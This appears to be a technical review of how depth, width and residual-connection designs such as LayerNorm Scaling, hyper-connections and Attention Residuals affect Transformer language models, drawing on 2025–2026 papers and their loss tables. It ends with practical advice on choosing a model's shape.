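Computer scientists have a different reason to value depth. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and a model has to say where each cup ends up. Following the shuffles in order takes one step per shuffle. But two consecutive shuffles can be combined into one, so a network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles.

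Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a Transformer can do this with four layers per round plus five extra. For a class of such tracking problems, 29 layers are enough for 64 steps, 45 for 1,024 and 77 for 262,144. With a fixed number of layers, the width would have to grow faster than any power of the number of steps, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. These results describe what a Transformer could do with suitable weights and an idealised form of attention. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists depth as one of several resources that determine what a Transformer can compute, along with width, numerical precision, the encoding of positions and the length of the input.

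To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary Transformers on a version of the cup problem and recorded how many steps each could track with at least 95% accuracy. Their fitted curves give these lengths:

| Layers | Width | Steps tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters but adds only seven steps to the length, while doubling the number of layers more than doubles the length. These figures are for the best of several training runs, so a typical run would do worse. Still, averaging 24 rough estimates wouldn't produce this growth. Standard Transformers can evidently learn to use their layers in sequence when doing so helps with the task.

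This is compatible with the evidence of averaging in language models. Most tokens in web text don't require long chains of hidden steps, so the problems that require them have little influence on the average loss. A few tasks could depend heavily on depth while the overall loss follows a smooth 1/L curve, which would also help explain why performance on school maths drops so much when engineers delete layers. A language model can also write out its intermediate steps, which reduces the need to fit them all into one pass through the network.

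### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

Early studies of model shape disagreed. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that performance depended mainly on the number of parameters and only weakly on shape. A theoretical study by Levine and colleagues that year implied that the best depth should grow only with the logarithm of the width. In 2022, Tay and colleagues reported that deeper, narrower models did better when adapted to new tasks. These studies predate current training methods, but the Chinchilla formula also predicts that shape has a weak effect near the best aspect ratio.

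Larger differences in shape do matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that a 36-layer model is consistently better than a 9-layer one when both have 1.01 billion parameters outside the embeddings. By the usual formula for parameter counts, their aspect ratios would be about 42 and 340, so only the 9-layer model lies outside the flat range. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* finds that, at 3 billion parameters, a 512-layer model does better than a 128-layer one on harder reasoning tests, provided training works well at that depth.

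Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, trained small models with 9, 12 and 18 layers and at three widths. Deepening the 12-layer model lowered the loss more per added parameter than widening it did. They also measured how well one attention head could replace another in the same layer. Widening the model made heads easier to replace, while deepening it hardly did, and they took this as a sign that new layers add more independent functions. But the wider models had more heads per layer, so each head had more possible replacements. When the number of candidates was held equal, widening and deepening increased replaceability by almost the same amount. Comparing heads within a layer also doesn't show whether whole layers can replace each other.

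The strongest claim against depth comes from Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, who argue that adding layers beyond a certain point makes a model worse. They attribute this to gradients that fade before they reach the early layers. The table sets their results beside the gaps that the Chinchilla formula would predict:

| Approximate size | Shallower model | Deeper model | Extra loss of the deeper model | Predicted by the formula |
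|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 layers, width 1,792 | 80 layers, width 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 3 billion | 40 layers, width 2,432 | 72 layers, width 1,792 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 64 layers, width 2,816 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The formula explains some of the gap at 1 billion parameters, where the deeper model is extremely narrow, but almost none at the larger sizes. The training set-up may explain much of the rest, because Fahim and Karim used one learning rate for every shape and trained each model only once. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate halved between 8 and 24 layers without a correction for depth. Raising the rate from its best value to 0.020 increased the loss by 0.023 in an 8-layer model but by 0.098 in a 20-layer one, which is close to the gaps in the table. That study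 used a different training algorithm, so the numbers don't carry over directly to Fahim and Karim's results, but a single learning rate could easily put their deeper models at a disadvantage.

The constant aspect ratio of 64 is also specific to language models of a particular design. In *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), which covers particle-physics models with 10 to 100 million parameters, the best ratio grows as the square root of the number of parameters, so the model gets wider while its depth stays almost constant. The best ratio also depends on the architecture. *Depth Memory* (2026) tests a modified Transformer using the DepthBench protocol, which varies a model's shape at a fixed number of parameters. With 400 million parameters, the modified model does best at moderate aspect ratios, but with 1.6 billion it keeps improving as it gets deeper.

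Comparing models by parameter count also leaves out some of the drawbacks of depth. A deeper, narrower model needs more memory for intermediate results during training than a shallower, wider one with the same number of parameters. It also takes longer to do the same amount of arithmetic, because each layer can't start until the one before it finishes.

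## Architectures meant to make added layers count

A Pre-LN model adds every sublayer's output to the residual stream with the same weight, and every later sublayer reads the same running sum. To make added layers more useful, researchers have changed the size of the updates, the normalisation of the sum, and which earlier outputs a layer can read. Most of these changes add almost no parameters. They differ much more in memory use and in whether their benefits grow with depth.

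### Rescaling the updates or the stream

LayerNorm Scaling, the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, divides each sublayer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number:

h_l = h_(l−1) + F(LN(h_(l−1)) / √l)

In layer 25, for example, each sublayer gets an input a fifth of the usual length. Peri-LN, also called Sandwich-LN, leaves the input alone and normalises the output:

h_l = h_(l−1) + LN_out(F(LN_in(h_(l−1))))

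DeepNorm and KEEL go back to normalising the sum, as in Post-LN, but first multiply the old state by a constant a so that the new output doesn't overwhelm it:

DeepNorm: h_l = LN(a h_(l−1) + F(h_(l−1)))

KEEL: h_l = LN(a h_(l−1) + F(LN(h_(l−1))))

For a model with L layers, DeepNorm sets a to the fourth root of 2L, which is 2.83 for 32 layers. KEEL sets it to the number of sublayers, which is 64 in the same model.

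A simple calculation with 64 sublayers shows how differently these rules treat early and late layers. We assume that the embedding and every sublayer output have length 1, and that each output is at right angles to what came before. For LayerNorm Scaling, we also assume that the output shrinks in proportion to the input.

| Rule | Turn at the first sublayer | Turn at the last sublayer | First update's share of the final squared length | Last update's share |
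|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, or Peri-LN with all gains at 1 | 45° | 7.1° | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 45° | 3.4° | 11% | 0.3% |
| Plain Post-LN | 45° | 45° | almost 0 | 50% |
| DeepNorm | 19.5° | 19.5° | 0.007% | 11% |
| KEEL | 0.9° | 0.9° | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Plain Post-LN almost completely erases the early layers' outputs. DeepNorm erases them more slowly. It also initializes several weight matrices at a quarter of their usual scale in a 32-layer model, so its first changes to the hidden state's direction are smaller than the table shows. KEEL preserves so much earlier content that the embedding supplies 98% of the final state, so its layers must learn to produce outputs with much larger norms before any of them matters.

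The LayerNorm Scaling row is the odd one. The method is supposed to strengthen late layers, yet with the same weights it makes the last update smaller relative to the stream. The theory behind it has a similar problem. For the scaled network, Sun and colleagues limit how strongly the output can depend on the input by a product of factors

1 + A/(l σ_l) + B/(l² σ_l²)

They also show that σ_l, the standard deviation of the stream, grows at least as fast as √l, so the factors approach 1 quickly enough that their product stays below a fixed value at any depth. For ordinary Pre-LN, they interpreted a bounded product as a sign that late layers behave like the identity, so any benefit must come from how the weights develop in training.

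Sun and colleagues report a lower loss at every size from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. In the largest test, they trained OLMo-7B on 20 billion tokens, and the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, which cuts perplexity by 17%. That is a big improvement for a change that adds no parameters. But the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of this size about seven times as many tokens, so the method may partly be speeding up early learning. It also helps less when combined with scaled initialisation, a common practice that starts the output weights smaller in deeper models.

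DeepNorm and KEEL mainly make training stable at great depth, which doesn't necessarily mean that a network needs all its layers. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepNorm made it possible to train Post-LN networks with up to thousands of layers. The 512-layer model in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* uses KEEL.

### Setting the angle directly

The norm-agnostic network of Figliolia and Millidge splits the hidden state into a length ρ and a direction r, where r always has the same standard length. From the sublayer's output, it removes the part that points along r and rescales the rest to the standard length, giving u. The new state is

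ρ (r + a_l m u)

Here a_l is one learned number per layer, and m is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on r. Because u is perpendicular to r, the layer turns the state by arctan(a_l m), whatever the state's length, and multiplies that length by √(1 + a_l² m²). With the best starting value, a_l = 1/√l, the turns start out the same as in the Pre-LN row of the table, but a late layer can learn to turn the state further by raising a_l alone.

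Figliolia and Millidge first tried multiplying each sublayer's ordinary output by ρ, without removing anything, and training was highly unstable. Early in training, a sublayer's output points largely along its input, so each sublayer mostly lengthens the state. If 64 sublayers each lengthened the state by 10%, it would grow to about 446 times its original length.

They trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward weights. Each model had 900 million parameters, with 150 million active for each token. On HellaSwag, which they considered their least noisy test, increasing depth from 18 to 40 layers raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.5% with the standard design and from 51.7% to 53.4% with the norm-agnostic one.

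The same formula lets the model estimate a layer's effect before computing it and skip the layer when the gate m is small. Models that skipped about 20–25% of their layer computations, and used the saved compute to train on more text, matched a full-depth model trained with the same total compute. So many tokens don't need every layer, even in a network built to give every layer equal influence.

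### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, or HC, replace the residual stream with several parallel streams, usually four. If H holds one stream per column, the rule is

H_l = H_(l−1) A + F(LN(H_(l−1) p)) qᵀ

The weights p set how much of each stream the sublayer reads, the weights q set how much of its output goes into each stream, and the matrix A sets how the streams mix. Each weight is a learned constant plus a correction that the model computes from the current token. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, every sublayer initially writes equally to all four streams, and the streams don't mix. The streams therefore start as identical copies, and the model behaves like an ordinary Pre-LN network until training makes them differ.

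Separate streams can reduce dilution. If 64 sublayers wrote to four streams in rotation, each stream would contain 16 updates instead of 64. Ignoring the embedding, each stream's length would be 4 instead of 8, and the next update would turn it by 14 degrees instead of 7. A stream can also preserve an early result if later layers don't write to it.

A signal passes through a mixing matrix at every sublayer, so small changes in its size can compound. If each matrix enlarged the signal by 5%, it would be almost 23 times as large after 64 sublayers. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, prevent this by keeping the entries of A non-negative and rescaling them until every row and column adds up to about 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones.

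A drawback of averaging streams is that it can make them alike, just as attention can make tokens alike. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% from the other at every sublayer, the difference between them is multiplied by 0.8 each time, so only about 11% of it is left after ten sublayers.

### Choosing among earlier outputs

*Attention Residuals*, from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, does away with the running sum. In the full version of the method, AttnRes for short, the input to sublayer l is a weighted average of the embedding v_0 and the separate outputs v_1, v_2 and so on of all earlier sublayers:

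h_l = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(w_l · norm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · norm(v_j))

The only important addition per sublayer is the vector w_l, called a query. The weights depend on the token because the outputs do. All queries start at zero, which makes the weights equal. An equal average differs from a sum only in scale, and the sublayer removes that difference when it normalises its input, so the network initially computes exactly what a Pre-LN network would.

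Training can move far from that starting point. Suppose a sublayer has 64 unrelated sources of equal length, and its query gives the latest one a score of 4 and the others 0. The latest output would supply 1.6% of the squared length in a plain sum, but supplies 98% with these scores. A late layer can therefore supply most of a later layer's input without producing a long output, if the later layer has learned to give it a high score.

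Full AttnRes must keep every sublayer's output available. Block AttnRes saves memory by adding up the outputs within a block, as usual, and applying the weights only to the embedding, the finished block sums and the current partial sum. In the Kimi Team's tests, about eight blocks were enough to get most of the benefit.

*Attention Residuals* trains models of five sizes, using settings chosen for the Pre-LN baseline. At the largest size, the loss was 1.719 with Pre-LN, 1.693 with Block AttnRes, 1.692 with Full AttnRes and 1.694 with a version of mHC. According to the fitted curves, Block AttnRes matches a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute.

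The team then trained two 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residuals and one with Block AttnRes. These are some of the results:

| Test | Ordinary residuals | Block AttnRes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math (competition problems) | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 59.1 | 62.2 |

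Block AttnRes matched or beat the baseline on all 15 tests. The team sees the larger gains on reasoning as a sign that later layers built on earlier results. The biggest gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is less certain than it looks because the test has only 198 questions and the difference is about 15 questions.

Smaller experiments show which parts of the method matter. In a 16-layer model with a baseline loss of 1.766, Full AttnRes reached 1.737. When each sublayer could use only the embedding and the last eight outputs, the loss was 1.764, so almost all of the gain depended on access to distant layers. Fixed weights that didn't depend on the token gave a loss of 1.749, keeping more than half of the gain, although the team emphasises the importance of token-dependent weights.

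### Other tests of Attention Residuals

*Depth Memory* compares several designs after choosing a separate learning rate for each. The figures are perplexities on held-out text:

| Design | 400 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Full AttnRes | 12.35 | not trained |
| Block AttnRes | 12.12 | 9.26 |
| mHC | 12.23 | 9.25 |
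| Linear Depth Memory | 12.08 | 9.15 |

Every alternative beat Pre-LN at both sizes. Block AttnRes beat the full version, contrary to the Kimi Team's ranking. Block AttnRes's loss was 0.049 lower than Pre-LN's at the smaller size and 0.023 lower at the larger.

Linear Depth Memory, the paper's own design, keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a small matrix that stores earlier outputs under learned keys. Each sublayer receives the stream plus whatever its query retrieves from the matrix. Each write updates the matrix using the difference between the new output and what the matrix would already have returned for that output's key. A version whose sublayers received only the retrieved content did worse than Pre-LN.

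Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found in *Delta Attention Residuals* that AttnRes worsened perplexity, from 29.70 to 31.76 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 17.43 to 18.58 in one with 7.6 billion. But they tested their own version, which averages over whole hidden states, while the Kimi Team's formula averages over the separate outputs. Each hidden state already contains all the earlier outputs, so neighbouring states are nearly identical and shifting weight between them barely changes the average.

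Luo and colleagues propose mixing each layer's change instead of its whole state. This is close to the original method, except that they add the mixture to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream. The change lowered the 7.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity to 16.00. Their training runs were very short. The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on about 330 million tokens, less than a third of a token per parameter.

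Smaller differences between implementations may matter too. The version in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) starts the queries at small random values and divides the scores by the square root of the width. The Kimi Team doesn't divide the scores, and says the queries must start at zero to keep training stable.

### Ten designs at the same size

None of these tests shows whether a design makes depth itself more useful, because a new design may improve a 16-layer model and a 32-layer model equally. *DepthBench*, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, therefore varies the model's shape. They trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on 8 billion tokens of educational web text, making the models narrower as they added layers. They tried four learning rates for each design, and the best one was the same for every shape. The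 rates were at least a factor of two apart, so they could have missed a smaller shift.

| Design | Loss with 16 layers, width 1,216 | Loss with 32 layers, width 896 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

Full AttnRes and HC kept improving up to 70 layers, at a width of only 640. LayerNorm Scaling, Peri-LN, DeepNorm and KEEL showed weak or inconsistent trends and did best at shallow or intermediate depths. So did mixture-of-depths attention, which lets attention read stored vectors from earlier layers. Block AttnRes did best with 20 layers, at 2.715, and was worse with 32, at 2.730. mHC did best with 24 layers.

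The deeper models are also narrower, so they use fewer parameters on embeddings and have more left for the layers. To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues ran a second series with a fixed 300 million parameters in the layers alone. HC and Full AttnRes again improved with depth, even as the models' total size fell. Deeper versions of both designs were also generally better at predicting code, science and maths, with the clearest gains in science and maths.

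In the Pre-LN model, the extra layers seem to have helped about as much as usual, but not enough to make up for the lost width. The Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 16 to 32 layers would lower the loss by 0.093, while narrowing the model from 1,216 to 896 would raise it by 0.112, for a net increase of 0.019. The measured increase was close to that, at 0.023.

This suggests that HC and Full AttnRes may instead succeed because a narrow hidden state limits them less, rather than because they gain more from each layer. HC's four streams of 896 numbers hold 3,584 numbers per token, and Full AttnRes keeps every earlier output, so both can carry much more information between layers than a single stream of the same width. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to add layers at a fixed width and compare how much each design improves.

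The Kimi Team's experiment with model shapes showed a smaller effect. With a fixed amount of training compute, the best aspect ratio moved from about 60 with ordinary residuals to about 45 with AttnRes. AttnRes was better at all 25 shapes, but at a ratio of 15 its best loss was 1.877, well above its minimum of 1.802. In *DepthBench*, Full AttnRes was still improving at a ratio of 9. The Kimi models used mixtures of experts, which may explain part of the difference. The results would agree better if the team used the block version for this experiment, since that version also does best at moderate depth in *DepthBench*.

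### The picture at 1.6 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 1.6 billion parameters with 28, 40 and 54 layers. Full AttnRes still improved with depth, but HC no longer showed a clear trend. At 500 million parameters, the shallowest HC model's gradients had exploded. Wang and colleagues think that HC needs more careful tuning at larger sizes. At 1.6 billion parameters, they used an untuned learning rate of 0.0005 for every design, so HC's result could reflect either a real limit of the design or a poor learning rate.

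*Depth Memory* adds its own design, Linear Depth Memory, to the same series. It had the lowest perplexity at all three shapes and improved steadily with depth, although at 400 million parameters HC was slightly better in the 32-layer model. At the largest size tested this way, the evidence that a new residual design makes depth more valuable therefore comes from three shapes for each of two designs.

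### Skipping, swapping and removing layers

The scores that set Pre-LN apart from Full AttnRes in Wang and colleagues' 32-layer models come from skipping one layer or swapping two. HC falls in between. The table gives the share of late-layer pairs with large effects:

| Design | Skipping changes a later update by more than 45% | Swapping changes the loss by more than 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1% | 8% |
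| HC | 7% | 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 16% | 46% |

A 15% increase is large. For the Pre-LN model, it would raise the loss from 2.78 to 3.20 and perplexity by about half. In HC and AttnRes, though, the order of the layers also affects which earlier results each layer reads, so some of the damage from swapping may come from layers reading the wrong results rather than from lost computation.

In both Pre-LN and HC, removing the first layer hurt accuracy on ARC-Easy most, and removing any other single layer usually did little harm. With Full AttnRes, more of the layers mattered, especially the first and last. HC therefore tolerates the loss of a layer much as Pre-LN does, although HC gains from added depth and Pre-LN doesn't.

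The results are compatible because they measure different things. With several streams, other routes may carry enough information to make up for one missing layer, even if the layers together lower the loss. ARC-Easy is also a coarse measure for models of this size. An engineer who judged the two designs only by removing single layers would conclude that HC has as many surplus layers as Pre-LN.

### Conflicting evidence on LayerNorm Scaling

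Sun and colleagues reported that LayerNorm Scaling made the layers of a small model much less alike, with most angular distances above 0.6. But in the corresponding plots in *DepthBench*, hidden states under LayerNorm Scaling look broadly similar across depth, much like those under Pre-LN.

The learning rate may explain the difference. For this plot, Wang and colleagues trained all designs at 0.002, while the best rate for LayerNorm Scaling was 0.01. They note that the rate strongly affects these measurements. The method may need a higher rate because the sublayers in layer 32 receive inputs 5.7 times shorter than usual, so their weights have to grow much larger to produce the same output. At a low rate, the weights in late layers may not grow enough. The 0.6 in the earlier study may also be a rescaled value, so we can't tell from the two plots whether the layers really differ.

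The loss comparison doesn't have this problem, because Wang and colleagues ran each design at its best rate. LayerNorm Scaling still didn't benefit consistently from deeper, narrower shapes.

Angular distance is also hard to compare between designs. For HC, Wang and colleagues joined the four streams into one vector, and for AttnRes they used the mixture that each layer reads. Two neighbouring mixtures can point in very different directions because the layers draw on different sources. The running sum makes neighbouring states alike, so the larger distances in these designs are partly a result of removing it.

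### Why the cheaper versions gain less from depth

Block AttnRes and mHC are the practical versions of AttnRes and HC, and both lost most of the benefit of depth in *DepthBench*. In Block AttnRes, the early layers gave almost no weight to the current partial sum and kept reading the embedding instead. This happened in 2 layers of the 16-layer model, 5 of the 24-layer model and 8 of the 32-layer model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a quarter of the deepest network therefore couldn't benefit from stacking.

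Those layers weren't necessarily wasted, since later layers could still use their combined output. But layers that all take the embedding as input work side by side, like one wide layer, instead of building on each other. Wang and colleagues link the problem to the time before the model saves its first block. That can't be the whole cause, because the first block of the 32-layer model ends after 4 layers and the stretch lasted for 8 layers.

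For mHC, the likely cause is the repeated averaging of streams. Wang and colleagues multiplied all the mixing matrices along the network and estimated how many of the four possible independent routes remained in the product. HC kept 2.5 to 2.8, while mHC kept only 1.4 to 1.7. In the 32-layer mHC models, the streams had become nearly parallel. The constraint that keeps the signal from growing also makes it harder for a late layer to separate early contributions.

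### The price of depth

Wang and colleagues measured how depth affects arithmetic, memory use and running time at a fixed number of parameters, using a 4,096-token prompt. Going from 16 to 70 layers raised the arithmetic from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the key-value cache, the memory in which attention stores vectors for earlier tokens. By their formulas, going from 16 to 32 layers adds about 17% to the arithmetic and 47% to the cache. Running time rose faster than the arithmetic, partly because narrow layers use a graphics processor less efficiently.

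The new designs add to this. Full AttnRes needed the most memory in these tests, and HC took the most processor time. In both cases the extra arithmetic is only about 1% for a 32-layer model. Most of the burden comes from moving vectors in and out of memory. *Attention Residuals* estimates this traffic for a network of 128 sublayers, in multiples of the width:

| Design | Numbers moved per token and sublayer |
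|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | 3 × width |
| Block AttnRes | 5.5 × width |
| Full AttnRes | 24 × width |
| mHC with four streams | 34 × width |

Good engineering can avoid much of this overhead. The Kimi Team measured less than 4% extra training time for Block AttnRes with the model split across many processors, and less than 2% extra delay in typical use. Without such work, the overhead can be severe. In Luo and colleagues' implementation, full AttnRes cut the training speed of a 36-layer model from 108,000 to 49,000 tokens per second and raised memory use from 22.5 to 52 gigabytes.

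### Use in released models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Block AttnRes, with about eight blocks according to Wang and colleagues. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* summarises the model's technical report as finding small but consistent improvements for about 4% more training cost and 2% more inference cost. In *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team cautions that the fact that the method favours deeper shapes is not by itself a reason to release a deeper model, because extra layers make a model slower to respond.

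The 48-billion-parameter model from the AttnRes experiment has the same basic architecture as Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot release. However, Kimi Linear uses ordinary residuals, as Raschka explains on a separate page also called *Attention Residuals*.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model with Block AttnRes, which has 80 billion parameters and uses blocks of eight sublayers. In preliminary tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, Block AttnRes lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.9 points. A simple version of Full AttnRes causes a threefold increase in the activations stored during training. The team avoided this by saving only the partial sum at each layer boundary and recomputing the rest.

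Wang and colleagues name DeepSeek V4 as a model with hyper-connections. Peri-LN, an older and simpler change, is already in Google's Gemma 2.

Developers of large models have found Block AttnRes worthwhile, but that doesn't confirm the most striking result in *DepthBench*, the steady gains from extreme depth. Those gains came from Full AttnRes and HC, while Block AttnRes improves models of ordinary shape.

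*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) modifies attention residuals by splitting each vector into parts and computing a separate mixture of earlier outputs for each part, without adding parameters. When the Kimi Team tried this with 16 parts in Block AttnRes, the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752, so it is unclear when separate mixtures help.

### Choosing between layers, width and a new design

For someone planning a new model, the evidence suggests this order:

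1. Decide how fast the model must respond and how much memory it can use. Tight limits favour width, because layers have to run in sequence and a deeper model of the same size needs a larger key-value cache.
2. If the model will use Pre-LN, start with an aspect ratio of roughly 40 to 75 and increase width and depth together. The Chinchilla formula gives little reason to search for a more exact ratio.
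3. Test a new residual design at that same shape before adding layers. Block AttnRes and mHC lowered the loss by about 0.02 to 0.05 in the Kimi Team's experiments and in *Depth Memory*, and Block AttnRes has the lower memory traffic.
4. Try a deeper, narrower shape only after that, with a separate search for the learning rate. Full AttnRes and Linear Depth Memory are the best candidates, since both still gained from depth at 1.6 billion parameters. Compare the models at equal training time and equal running cost, because a deeper model can win at equal size and still lose to a wider one that uses the same hardware for the same number of hours.
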